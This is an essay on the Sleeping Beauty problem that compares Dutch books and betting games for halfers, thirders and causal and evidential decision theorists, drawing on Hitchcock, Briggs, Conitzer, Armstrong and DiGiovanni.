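Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 Dutch book exploits the causal halfer's willingness to pay 1/2. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands Tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed Heads. Both bets are fair at a credence of 1/2, and a tiny bonus for accepting makes them attractive. She loses about 5 either way, because after Heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after Tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice.

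The bookmaker must offer the second bet at every waking. As Zhang recounts, Hitchcock rejected an earlier Dutch book by Joseph Halpern, aimed at thirders, because it involved deception. In that book, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. When she wakes, she takes another that loses 20 on Heads and wins 10 on Tails. If the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, she loses 5 either way, but if she knows his plan, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, and she refuses. If he offers it at both wakings, she gains 5 after Tails. Hitchcock's solution is for the bookmaker to take the same drug and sleep on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he can't treat the wakings differently.

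Briggs's Dutch book from 2010 works because the evidential thirder is too confident in bets on Tails. The table shows both books' payoffs without the bonuses.

| Bet | Hitchcock, Heads | Hitchcock, Tails | Briggs, Heads | Briggs, Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | −15 | +15 | +15 | −15 |
| At each waking | +10 | −10 | −20 | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

All four agents accept the Sunday bets, since everyone gives Heads a credence of 1/2 before the experiment. They differ over the bets at each waking. The evidential thirder values Briggs's at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so any bonus persuades her to accept. The same calculation for each agent gives:

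| Agent | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet | Value of Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 0 | −7.5 |
| Causal thirder | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Evidential halfer (hybrid rule) | −5 | −5 |
| Evidential thirder | −10 | 0 |

Each book catches one agent, and the causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both waking bets.

The causal halfer's trouble resembles a prisoner's dilemma played against a clone. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a version in which two people each decide whether to open a box. Each does better by opening it, whatever the other does, but each has an expected payoff of −10 if both open and gets 0 if neither does. CDT recommends opening the box even when the other player is a clone who is sure to do the same. Someone who accepts that advice has little reason to think Hitchcock's Dutch book shows that Beauty's credence is mistaken.

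Zhang concludes instead that CDT is unsuitable for the problem and EDT is suitable. Since EDT leads thirders to accept the bets in Briggs's Dutch book, Zhang takes the right credence to be 1/2. The first of Zhang's three reasons for rejecting CDT here is that CDT suits cases like Newcomb's problem, where the relevant facts lie in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday choice is still to come. But CDT holds fixed whatever the present act cannot influence, whether past or future, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's.

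Zhang also argues that a causal halfer could avoid the loss by refusing to take part. If she expects to accept on the other day, both accepting and refusing now have negative expected value unless the bonus is above 10/3. This is true, but she can't leave the experiment when the bookmaker offers the bet. An agent who has to avoid a series of bets because she foresees her own choices has conceded most of what Hitchcock wanted to show. Zhang also observes that the causal halfer's losses grow if the researchers wake her 100 times. This is a problem for the causal halfer, but a causal thirder would then pay at most 1/101, so rejecting CDT would need a further argument.

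### Briggs's safety result

Briggs also proves that no Dutch book can catch a causal thirder or an evidential halfer in problems of this kind. Both use the sum that settled the passenger's bet, and accept exactly when it is positive:

Σ*w* P(*w*) × N(*w*) × X(*w*)

Here N(*w*) is the number of wakings in world *w* and X(*w*) is what the bet pays at each of them. The evidential halfer calculates this sum directly, and the causal thirder divides it by the average number of wakings. In Beauty's case that average is 3/2, so the causal thirder gets −3.33 where the evidential halfer gets −5. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sum's sign, so the two agree on whether a bet is worth accepting.

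The proof compares Beauty with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each world, with stakes adjusted for the number of wakings. Teller had shown in 1973 that such an agent is safe from Dutch books if she updates in the ordinary way. Any Dutch book against Beauty would also yield one against the imaginary agent, so Beauty is safe too. This is because every bet she accepts raises her expected winnings as calculated on Sunday, and a set of bets with a positive total expectation can't lose money in every world.

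Briggs assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at all wakings she can't tell apart, that her accepting a bet is no evidence about how the coin landed, and that accepting has no effects beyond the payoff. Conitzer points out that Briggs also implicitly assumes Beauty has the same evidence every time she wakes. If her evidence differs between wakings, the sum no longer describes how an agent who follows the wide version of the hybrid rule evaluates a bet. Conitzer uses rooms of different colours to build a Dutch book against such an agent.

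### Games in which the payoffs add up

Avoiding a sure loss is a low standard. Conitzer proves a stronger result for what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and the effect of each act on her total payout doesn't depend on her other acts. A causal thirder maximises her expected payout in every such game, even if her evidence differs between wakings.

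The proof splits the expected payout into one part for each information set. Each waking in a set contributes the prior probability of the coin outcome that leads to it, multiplied by the payoff of Beauty's act there. A thirder's credence in being at a given waking is proportional to that same probability, so when she picks the act with the best expected payoff for her present waking, she also maximises that set's part of the total.

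In one game, pressing Left pays 3 if the coin landed Heads, and pressing Right pays 2 if it landed Tails. A causal halfer gives Heads and Tails equal credence, so she values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, and she presses Left. But she would press Right twice after Tails, so always pressing Right is worth 2 in advance, while always pressing Left is worth only 3/2. If Left pays 5 instead of 3, the evidential thirder makes the worse choice. She values Left at 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so she presses Right, although always pressing Left is now worth 5/2 in advance and always pressing Right is still worth 2. An agent who follows the hybrid rule makes the better choice in both games.

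Conitzer doesn't extend his result to evidential halfers, because he thinks they must use the wide version of the hybrid rule. Under the strict version, payoffs from wakings with other evidence cancel, leaving the sum that the causal thirder maximises. The strict version therefore also gives the highest expected payout in every additive game.

The two agents can choose differently in games that are not additive. In Conitzer's game Three Awakenings, the researchers toss no coin and wake Beauty on three days, and each day she presses Left or Right. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, 0 if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right now raises her payout from 200 to 300. If she presses Right on both, it raises her payout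 from 0 to 100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every day and gets 100. Under the hybrid rule, Beauty compares 200 for always pressing Left with 100 for always pressing Right, and presses Left. If she can randomise, she does better still by pressing Right with a probability of about 0.15, for an expected payout of about 221.

Conitzer designed this game as a warning about inferring which beliefs are correct from how much they earn. James Shaw had described a game in which a causal thirder earns 200 although she could have averaged 250, and took this as evidence against thirding. Three Awakenings produces the same kind of failure without a coin whose probability could be disputed. Conitzer then adds a coin that leads to the original game with probability 99% and otherwise to a game that pays 100 for each press of Left. A causal decision theorist with the correct credence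 still presses Right. If she swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn more, but her credence would still be wrong.

### Armstrong's bets without a credence about the day

If payouts can't settle what Beauty should believe, one response is to work out how she should bet without first deciding what she should believe. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does this using only the coin's ordinary probabilities, Beauty's values, and the links between her decisions at different wakings.

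Armstrong's example is a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails, offered at each waking for a price *x*. On Sunday, Beauty works out which policy she wants to follow. If she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should buy at any price below 2/3, as a causal thirder would. But suppose she regards the Monday and Tuesday wakings as two people and cares about their average winnings. After Tails each of them gains 1 − *x*, so the average is also 1 − *x*, and buying is worth

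1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*

Her limit is now 1/2, although her probabilities for the coin are the same as before.

Beauty can make this plan on Sunday and follow it each time she wakes, on the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Some versions of the problem have no Sunday self, because an experimenter creates one or two people after the toss. For these, Armstrong adds the principle that identical agents facing identical choices, consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however the situation came about. The newly created people should therefore bet as if they had once been a single Beauty making a plan.

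Selfish copies are harder to deal with because each wants the money for herself. Armstrong finds two ways to define their selfishness. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White. After Heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that one. After Tails, both exist. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, so she doesn't care what Snow White wins or loses when Snow White exists alone. A psychologically selfish Beauty identifies with whichever of them exists after Heads, but after Tails she too cares only about herself.

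| What Beauty values | Heads, Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 2/3 |
| Average winnings | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Her own, physically selfish | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |
| Her own, psychologically selfish | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |

Armstrong needs one more principle to derive the prices for selfish agents, namely that agents should make the same decision if their possible joint decisions lead to the same utilities. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this principle brings in evidential reasoning.

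Averaging also makes Beauty's highest price depend on whom she includes. If she averages over herself, her copies and *n* bystanders who never bet, that price is (2 + 2*n*)/(4 + 3*n*). This is 1/2 with no bystanders and 4/7 with one, and it approaches 2/3 as *n* grows. Armstrong points out that the self-sampling assumption has a similar problem, since its probabilities depend on who belongs to the reference class.

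The theory also covers agents who aren't identical. Armstrong calls a belief about how two agents' decisions are connected a "self-confirming linking" if it becomes true when both agents believe it. Suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. The belief that the copies will make the same decision at any price below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05 is self-confirming, so they can rely on it at those prices.

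The theory agrees with the hybrid rule in Beauty's problem because she wakes whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so there is no world to drop. Replacing *U* in the hybrid rule's formula with the values in Armstrong's first two rows gives the same prices. An agent who values the average would then bet at even odds for reasons unrelated to her credence.

### The case for updating on location

DiGiovanni's essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the evidential thirder, who loses money to Briggs's Dutch book. He holds that an earlier plan does not bind someone who never adopted it. If Beauty can make a commitment on Sunday, she sees that the two bets together lose money and commits to accepting only the first, so evidential thirders who can make commitments can't be exploited. If she has made no commitment, she wakes with a credence of 2/3 in Tails and has no reason to refuse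 the second bet.

A critic might say that Beauty doesn't really hold her updated beliefs if she would pay to stop herself from acting on them. DiGiovanni replies that under EDT, an agent chooses the best of the acts available to her. A commitment removes some acts, and it doesn't matter what she would have chosen if they were still available. She uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make. The critic might still insist, as a basic principle, that acts should be optimal from the Sunday standpoint. DiGiovanni can't prove this principle wrong, but he sees no appeal in it. He thinks that on waking, Beauty should consider both how likely Tails is and what her choice implies about the other waking.

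A comment on the essay compares using thirding and EDT together to following two recipes for purple paint. One recipe adds the red before the blue and the other adds it after, so someone who follows both adds too much red. DiGiovanni answers that thirding concerns what to believe and EDT concerns what to do, so they aren't rival recipes for the same thing.

DiGiovanni also thinks it strange to choose beliefs to suit a decision theory. Many people are unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct, but their uncertainty about how to act shouldn't change how likely they think Tails is. The objection to the evidential thirder also depends on Beauty caring about her other wakings, so a selfish Beauty would have to adopt different beliefs from an altruistic one. Conitzer's example of the inverted credence supports DiGiovanni's view, since it shows that false beliefs can lead to higher earnings.

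DiGiovanni thinks updating on location has its own justification. To work out how likely her present experience is in a given world, Beauty must consider how likely she was to exist there and, if she did, how likely she was to be each of its observers. If every observer's position is equally likely to be hers, and worlds with more observers were more likely to include her, the result is the self-indication assumption. If she was certain to exist in any suitable world, the result is the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class. Using the minimal reference class requires her to say that she could only have been the observer she is. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for that view but doesn't find it obvious.

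Finally, he argues that refusing to update does not guarantee good bets. Suppose ten people sit in separate cubicles. After Heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and after Tails all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket can accept a deal that pays 1 + *C* after Heads and costs 1 after Tails. Somebody has a red jacket either way, so a person who follows the Halfer Rule keeps her credence in Heads at 1/2 when she sees her red jacket. If she cares only about her own winnings, she values the deal at 1/2 × (1 + *C*) − 1/2 = *C*/2 and accepts it for any positive *C*. But before the toss she had only a 1/20 chance of winning, so the policy of accepting was worth (1 + *C*)/20 − 1/2, which is negative for any *C* below 9.

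### An answer to the defence

The red jackets show a limit of halfing, but the hybrid rule as stated doesn't fail here, because it assumes an agent who cares equally about all its instances. If the ten people share their values and choose alike, a person with a red jacket values the deal at 1/2 × (1 + *C*) − 1/2 × 10. This is positive only when *C* is more than 9, which matches the advance plan. A physically selfish agent can reach the same answer with Armstrong's method, by choosing a policy and assigning zero value to the nine cases in which someone else gets the only jacket.

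Most of what DiGiovanni says about belief is also compatible with the hybrid rule. The rule's formula doesn't use a credence about which waking this is, so a thirder could report a credence of 1/3 in Heads and still use the rule to choose her bets. She also doesn't have to change her beliefs when her values change. All four kinds of Beauty in Armstrong's table use the same probabilities for the coin, and their prices differ only because they value the outcomes differently. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way.

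The remaining disagreement is about whether Beauty should give Tails extra weight when she chooses. DiGiovanni says that the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. That is a reason to reject full updatelessness, but Beauty doesn't know which way the coin landed, so she has to weigh both outcomes whichever rule she follows.

The evidential thirder double counts when she values Briggs's waking bet, as the passenger and the driver did. She multiplies her combined winnings of 10 by her credence of 1/3 in Monday with Tails, and again by her credence of 1/3 in Tuesday. If she had learned from a witness that Tails was twice as likely as Heads, she would be right to multiply 10 by 2/3, and her Sunday plan would include doing so after such a report. But a witness might have reported Heads instead, whereas Beauty wakes whichever way the coin lands. She therefore knows on Sunday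 that her credence in Tails will rise to 2/3 even if the coin lands Heads.

DiGiovanni can reply that "I am awake now" is something Beauty couldn't have known on Sunday, and that learning it changes her credence in the ordinary way. This position is consistent, and Briggs's book doesn't refute it. But it means that on Sunday Beauty would pay almost 5 to stop herself from accepting the waking bet, even though when she wakes she will care about the same total winnings and will have learned no new fact about the world.

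## Waking in rooms of different colours

In the original Sleeping Beauty problem all wakings look alike, so the strict and wide versions of the hybrid rule lead to the same choices. The two versions differ in Conitzer's variant, where the rooms have different colours. He constructs a Dutch book against an agent who follows the wide version and so counts correlated acts even where her evidence is different.

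### Four sequences of rooms

Researchers wake Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. On waking, she can learn only the colour of her room. Two fair coins determine the colours. The Monday coin makes Monday's room white or black. The Tuesday coin lands either "grey", which makes Tuesday's room grey, or "opposite", which makes it black if Monday's was white and white if Monday's was black. This gives four possible worlds, each with probability 1/4.

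Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the Tuesday coin lands grey. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin landed opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room. The table shows her net gains if she accepts every bet.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
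|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's waking bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's waking bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Judged in advance, the Sunday bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = 1, and always accepting the waking bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. The best advance plan is therefore to take the Sunday bet and refuse the waking bet. The bookmaker is sure to profit only if Beauty accepts the waking bet.

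### The missing black room

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She rules out the world in which the rooms are black and then grey, and gives each of the other three worlds a credence of 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree on these numbers, since each remaining world contains exactly one waking in a white room.

Under the wide version, she now asks what to expect if she accepts. The black room is exactly like the white one apart from its colour, so her accepting here is strong evidence that she also accepts there. If the rooms are white and then grey, she makes one bet and loses 24. In either of the other two worlds she makes two bets and wins 9 on each. Accepting is worth

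1/3 × (−24) + 2/3 × 18 = −8 + 12 = 4

so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room, and she loses 2 however the coins landed.

Three of the four original worlds contain a black room. Beauty counts the black-room bets she wins in two of them but leaves out the third, where she loses 24 on the black-room bet. Conitzer describes this as a selection bias. If she included that world and gave all four a probability of 1/4, she would get −3, the policy's expected value in advance. Because of the same bias, she would pay up to 26.4 for a ticket that pays 33 after opposite, although buying it at every opportunity breaks even at a price of 22.

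Under the strict version, only the white-room bet depends on her choice, so accepting is worth

1/3 × (−24) + 2/3 × 9 = −8 + 6 = −2

and she declines. A causal thirder does the same sum and also declines. These values fit the advance plan. The chance that Beauty wakes in a white room at some point is 3/4, so a policy of accepting there costs 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 in advance. Accepting in black rooms costs another 1.5, which brings the total to 3.

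Briggs's safety result assumes that Beauty has the same evidence at every waking, so it does not cover the wide version. Conitzer explains the failure from a causal thirder's point of view. An evidential decision theorist counts the effect of an act too often, once for every waking that resembles the present one. A halfer gives too little weight to worlds with several wakings that she can't tell apart from the present one. The two errors cancel when the wakings that resemble the present one are exactly those she can't tell apart from it. A white waking and a black waking resemble each other, but Beauty can tell them apart, so only the first error remains.

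The wide version can also do badly without a sure loss. In a simpler game, which Conitzer gives in a footnote, a coin lands Heads, Tails or Edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a white room after Heads, once in a black room after Tails, and once in each after Edge. The colours are added here. At each waking, pressing Left pays 3 if the coin landed Heads or Tails, and pressing Right pays 2 if it landed Edge. Always pressing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 in advance, and always pressing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. But in a white room Beauty rules out Tails and assigns Heads and Edge probability 1/2 each. Under the wide version, Left is worth 3/2 and Right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, so she presses Right. Under the strict version, Right is worth only 1/2 × 2 = 1 more than doing nothing, so she presses Left.

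### Red paper, blue paper and a fly

Technicolor Beauty, a case Titelbaum (2008) uses to argue for thirding, adds a die roll and coloured paper to the original problem. A friend on the research team rolls the die and, if the result is odd, puts a red piece of paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and a blue one there on Tuesday. If the result is even, he reverses the colours. The die roll is independent of the coin toss.

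When Beauty sees red paper, the Halfer Rule excludes only the world in which the coin landed Heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coin landed Heads in only one of them, so her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. Seeing blue paper also lowers it to 1/3. Titelbaum argues that her credence should already be 1/3 after she wakes but before she sees the paper, because she knows it will be 1/3 whichever colour she sees. At that moment she is in the same position as the original Beauty, who should therefore also answer 1/3.

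An agent who follows the Halfer Rule does not accept that argument. Her credence is 1/2 until she looks and 1/3 afterwards. Titelbaum considers this a serious strike against the approach, which he discusses in Joseph Halpern's version, because the paper could be almost anything. A fly might buzz into the room, or an experimenter might cough in the middle of a question. If a fly appears at any given waking with probability *q*, independently of the other waking, the Halfer Rule gives Heads a credence of

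*q* ÷ (*q* + 2*q* − *q*²) = 1/(3 − *q*)

when Beauty sees one. With *q* = 1/10, that is about 0.34. If she notices that there is no fly, the same formula with 9/10 in place of *q* gives about 0.48. Both are below the 1/2 she began with.

If she follows the strict version, the fly affects her bets less than her credence. Suppose the bookmaker offers her a ticket at every waking that costs *c* and pays 1 after Heads. Before she looks at the paper, she will pay at most 1/3, as in the original problem, because she counts two tickets after Tails. After she sees red, she values the ticket at 1/3 × (1 − *c*) − 2/3 × *c*, so she will still pay at most 1/3. The extra waking after Tails now appears in the probabilities instead of the payoffs.

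Under the wide version, Beauty lowers her credence in Heads to 1/3 when she sees red paper, but still counts two tickets after Tails, one for each waking. She values the ticket at 1/3 × (1 − *c*) − 2/3 × 2*c*, so the most she will pay falls to 1/5. An evidential thirder has the same limit, so Briggs's Dutch book now works against Beauty too. Real wakings are full of details that are unlikely to recur exactly, so in practice an agent who follows the wide version will usually bet like an evidential thirder.

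Conitzer's case has nearly the same structure as Technicolor Beauty, with the grey room in place of sleeping through Tuesday. Conitzer added the grey room so that Beauty would always wake twice, which makes her credences harder to dispute. In Technicolor Beauty, the philosopher John Pittard thinks that a halfer's credence should remain at 1/2 when she sees the paper. She can get this result by treating her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world. If the coin landed Heads and Monday's paper was red, the draw is certain to produce red. After Tails it produces red only half the time, which offsets there being two Tails worlds and only one Heads world. But in the version with a grey room, every world has two wakings, so the draw produces white with probability 1/2 in each of the three remaining worlds, and her credence in each stays at 1/3.

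A halfer could still avoid the problem by putting white and black wakings in one reference class and leaving grey ones out. White then has probability 1 in the world with a grey Tuesday and 1/2 in the other two, which raises Beauty's credence in grey to 1/2. She values the waking bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, which is correct. Conitzer doubts that anyone could justify this class without mentioning where the bookmaker offers bets, and he finds it hard to accept that credences should depend on where bets are offered.

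### How much correlation the bookmaker needs

The Dutch book relies on Beauty's white-room act being evidence about her black-room act. Conitzer defends this with the examples of Kim's kindness and the neurological examination, and points out that the correlation need not be perfect. Suppose that accepting in a white room raises Beauty's probability of accepting in a black room by *d*, compared with refusing. Accepting is then worth

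1/3 × (−24) + 2/3 × (9 + 9*d*) = 6*d* − 2

This is positive whenever *d* is above 1/3. If Beauty is 99% confident that she makes the same decision in both rooms, *d* is 0.98 and accepting is worth 3.88. So she can still be certain to lose even if she takes seriously the possibility that colour affects her decisions.

The example also works without memory loss. In another version, Conitzer replaces the two wakings with two people, White and Black, who think alike, bet from a joint account and cannot communicate. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. On Sunday each takes half of the original Sunday bet. When White wakes, her credence that both are awake is 2/3, and she assumes that Black will decide as she does. She values the waking bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts it, as does Black if she wakes. Combined with the Sunday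 bets, this loses their joint account 2 whoever wakes.

Conitzer grants that a loss by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one, because rational players in a prisoner's dilemma also reach an outcome that is worse for both than cooperating. But unlike those players, White and Black want exactly the same thing. The bookmaker also needs no special knowledge, because he can send two agents, each of whom sleeps and wakes at the same times as one of the women and knows only what she knows.

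He concludes that the argument is a serious problem for EDT. An evidential decision theorist might restrict the theory to cases like Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about something in the environment and not about another decision. He isn't sure this boundary can be drawn coherently, and he thinks the restricted theory would still be suspect.

This blames the loss entirely on EDT, but the loss depends equally on Beauty's update. An evidential decision theorist who kept all four worlds would value the waking bet at −3 and refuse it. The Dutch book shows that an agent can't safely count acts in black rooms while ignoring a world that contains a black room, but it doesn't show which of these two practices she should change.

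### Whether Beauty may ignore the symmetry

The strict version keeps the update and stops counting the black room. This looks to Conitzer like refusing to learn from obvious evidence about what she does in black rooms.

However, the strict version doesn't require her to ignore that evidence. Accepting in the white room makes her 2 worse off in expectation, whether she is sure that she accepts in black rooms or sure that she refuses in them. Her beliefs about black rooms don't affect the comparison, so she can believe whatever the evidence supports. After she refuses in the white room, she can infer from the symmetry that she refuses in black rooms too. She just doesn't count what happens there as an advantage or disadvantage of her present choice.

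It is harder to explain why she should treat other white rooms differently from black ones. In Sleeping Beauty, an agent who follows the hybrid rule counts the bet she makes on the other day, although nothing she does today can affect it. If she counts it because her acts are correlated, she should also count correlated acts in black rooms. An evidential decision theorist who follows the strict version therefore needs some other reason to treat the rooms differently.

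One possible reason is that she is filling in a plan with one entry for each information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) similarly treats an EDT agent with a poor memory as able to decide or commit only for the current information set, and a CDT agent as able to do so only for the current decision node. It also argues that, despite these limits, artificial agents and teams should judge an act by its effect on expected utility as calculated before the game began. That standard supports the strict version in Conitzer's case, where accepting in the white room lowers expected utility by 1.5.

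This makes the strict version coherent as a planning rule, but that version is no longer based on the idea that an agent should care about everything her act is evidence for.

### Two coins that look the same

Beauty still uses the Halfer Rule to revise her credences even if she follows the strict version. Conitzer gives another example, which he considers fatal to that rule as an account of belief. Beauty again wakes on both days and forgets the first waking. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday, then show her the result of coin one on Monday and of coin two on Tuesday. The coins look identical, so seeing one does not tell her the day.

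Suppose Beauty wakes and sees Heads. The Halfer Rule gives her a credence of 1/3 that the two coins landed the same way, although the obvious answer is 1/2, because today's result reveals nothing about the other fair coin. The rule excludes only the world in which both coins landed Tails. This leaves three equally likely worlds: both coins landed Heads, only coin one did, or only coin two did. The coins match only in the first. If she sees Tails, her credence in a match is also 1/3.

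Thirding gives a probability of 1/2 that the coins match. The world in which both coins landed Heads contains two wakings at which Beauty sees Heads, and the other two worlds contain one each, so half of the four wakings are in the world where the coins match.

The Halfer Rule's answer conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, someone who is certain today that she will have a particular credence tomorrow should already have it. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that her credence in a match will be 1/3 on both Monday and Tuesday. But her credence on Sunday is 1/2, as it should be for fair coins.

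Halfers often make the same objection to thirders, whose credence in Heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday in the original problem. Adam Elga accepted the objection and considered the problem a counterexample to the Reflection Principle. Conitzer thinks the thirder's violation is less serious, if it is one at all, because Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday and should consider the two days together. After Heads, she sleeps through Tuesday, and if she could notice this in her sleep, she would be certain of Heads.

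Averaging over the two days makes his point precise. A thirder's credence in Heads on Monday is 1/3. On Tuesday it is 1/3 if the coin landed Tails. If the coin landed Heads, she is still asleep on Tuesday, and her credence would be 1 if she noticed this. Her average credence for Tuesday is therefore 2/3, and the average over both days is 1/2, the same as her credence on Sunday. In the case with two coins, there is no sleeping day to balance the others. Beauty's credence in a match is 1/3 at every waking in every world, so the average is also 1/3.

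Conitzer sharpens the conflict by having the researchers tell Beauty the day a little later in each waking. If she has seen Heads and learns that it is Monday, only two worlds remain, and the coins match in one of them, so her credence in a match rises to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 if she learns that it is Tuesday. So while she waits for the announcement, her credence is 1/3, and she knows it will become 1/2 whichever day the researchers announce. She doesn't sleep or forget anything in between, so the drug can't explain the change.

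A halfer could again treat her waking as a random draw from all her wakings, which gives the correct 1/2. To test this idea, Conitzer supposes that the researchers wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed Heads. A halfer must then give each of the three remaining worlds 1/3, as the random draw does, because the only reason to favour the world with two Heads is that it contains more wakings, which is a thirder's reason. But the halfer's credence after seeing Heads now depends on whether the researchers would have woken her after Tails. The random draw also leads to Pittard's own puzzle, in which two people with the same information have different credences, and a third party could profit by betting with both of them.

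### Betting that the coins match

Suppose the bookmaker offers Beauty a ticket at every waking that costs *c* and pays 1 if the coins match. When she sees Heads, the strict version has her count the tickets she buys on seeing Heads. She buys two if both coins landed Heads and one in each of the other worlds:

1/3 × 2(1 − *c*) − 2/3 × *c* = 2/3 − 4*c*/3

Her limit is 1/2, as it should be. Her low credence in a match does no harm, because the matching world holds two of her bets. Under the wide version she also counts the tickets she buys on seeing Tails, so there are two tickets in every world:

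1/3 × 2(1 − *c*) − 2/3 × 2*c* = 2/3 − 2*c*

Her limit is now 1/3. The bets no longer correct her credence.

Now suppose the bookmaker sells at most one ticket for the whole experiment. He offers it to Beauty at each waking, and she buys it for 0.4 if she says yes at least once. In advance, a policy of saying yes at every waking is worth 1/2 − 0.4 = 0.1. Under the wide version, Beauty sees Heads and reasons that if she says yes now, she says yes on both days. She then has one ticket in each of the three remaining worlds, which is worth 1/3 − 0.4, or about −0.07. She therefore refuses, and she refuses after seeing Tails for the same reason.

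This is the reverse of what happened in the white room, where the bet looked too good because the dropped world was one in which the correlated act lost. The world dropped here is the one in which both coins landed Tails. Saying yes after Tails would have won in that world, so dropping it makes the ticket look too expensive.

Changing how often the bookmaker settles the bet doesn't justify the Halfer Rule's credence of 1/3 either. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, people often say that Beauty should act on a probability of 1/2 if the bookmaker settles once per experiment and 1/3 if he settles at every waking. *Beauty and the Bets*, an essay that defends halfing, calls this a misconception and traces it to two ways of scoring her answers. Whether or not it is a misconception, the fair price of a ticket on matching coins here is 1/2 under both arrangements.

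The strict version gives no clear advice about the single ticket. If Beauty expects to say no after Tails, then saying yes after Heads is worth 1/3 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 0.4, or about −0.07, so she says no. If she expects to say yes after Tails, she will already get the ticket whenever either coin landed Tails. Saying yes after Heads then makes a difference only if both coins landed Heads, so it is worth 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, and she says yes. Both policies are stable, but always saying yes earns 0.1 on average, while always saying no earns nothing.

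### What each repair costs

Beauty can avoid the wide version's losses by switching to CDT with thirding, by following the strict version, or by keeping every world whatever colour or coin she sees. The table compares the results. The last column assumes that, under CDT with thirding, she expects to give the same answer at every waking.

| Agent | Value of the waking bet in a white room | Highest price per waking for a ticket on a match | Single ticket on a match at 0.4 |
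|---|---|---|---|
| Wide hybrid rule | +4 | 1/3 | Refuses |
| Strict hybrid rule | −2 | 1/2 | Either answer is stable |
| CDT with thirding | −2 | 1/2 | Only accepting is stable |
| No update on the colour or coin | −3 | 1/2 | Accepts |

CDT with thirding gives good results throughout the table, and Conitzer's result about additive games supports it. Its weakness is coordination, as in Three Awakenings. In the box-opening game from *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, pairs of causal decision theorists lose $5 each, while pairs of evidential decision theorists gain $5 each on average. According to the essay, this doesn't make the causal players irrational, because a player who kept her box closed while her causal partner opened hers would expect to lose $15. But two players who know they think alike can regret having a theory that costs them $10 each.

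Thirding must also answer the objection that Beauty changes her credence in Heads without learning a fact about the world. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that a standard Bayesian framework can represent the original problem, and that thirding then satisfies the usual principles of rationality. Combining thirding with CDT may cause other problems, since one paper that cites Conitzer is titled *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*. If such a Dutch book succeeds, it must break one of the conditions of Conitzer's proof, for instance by letting Beauty's bets affect her later wakings or the outcomes of other bets.

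The strict version also leads to poor coordination, but only between rooms of different colours. Suppose Beauty wakes once in a white room and once in a black one, in random order. She gets 10 if she presses Left both times, 4 if she presses Right both times, and nothing if she presses one of each. If she expects to press Right in the black room, then under the strict version she should press Right in the white room, since 4 is better than nothing. She can be stuck with 4 even though she knows she would press Left in both rooms if she pressed it in either. Under the wide version, she compares 10 with 4 and presses Left. The wide version does no harm here because every world contains both colours, so she has no worlds to drop.

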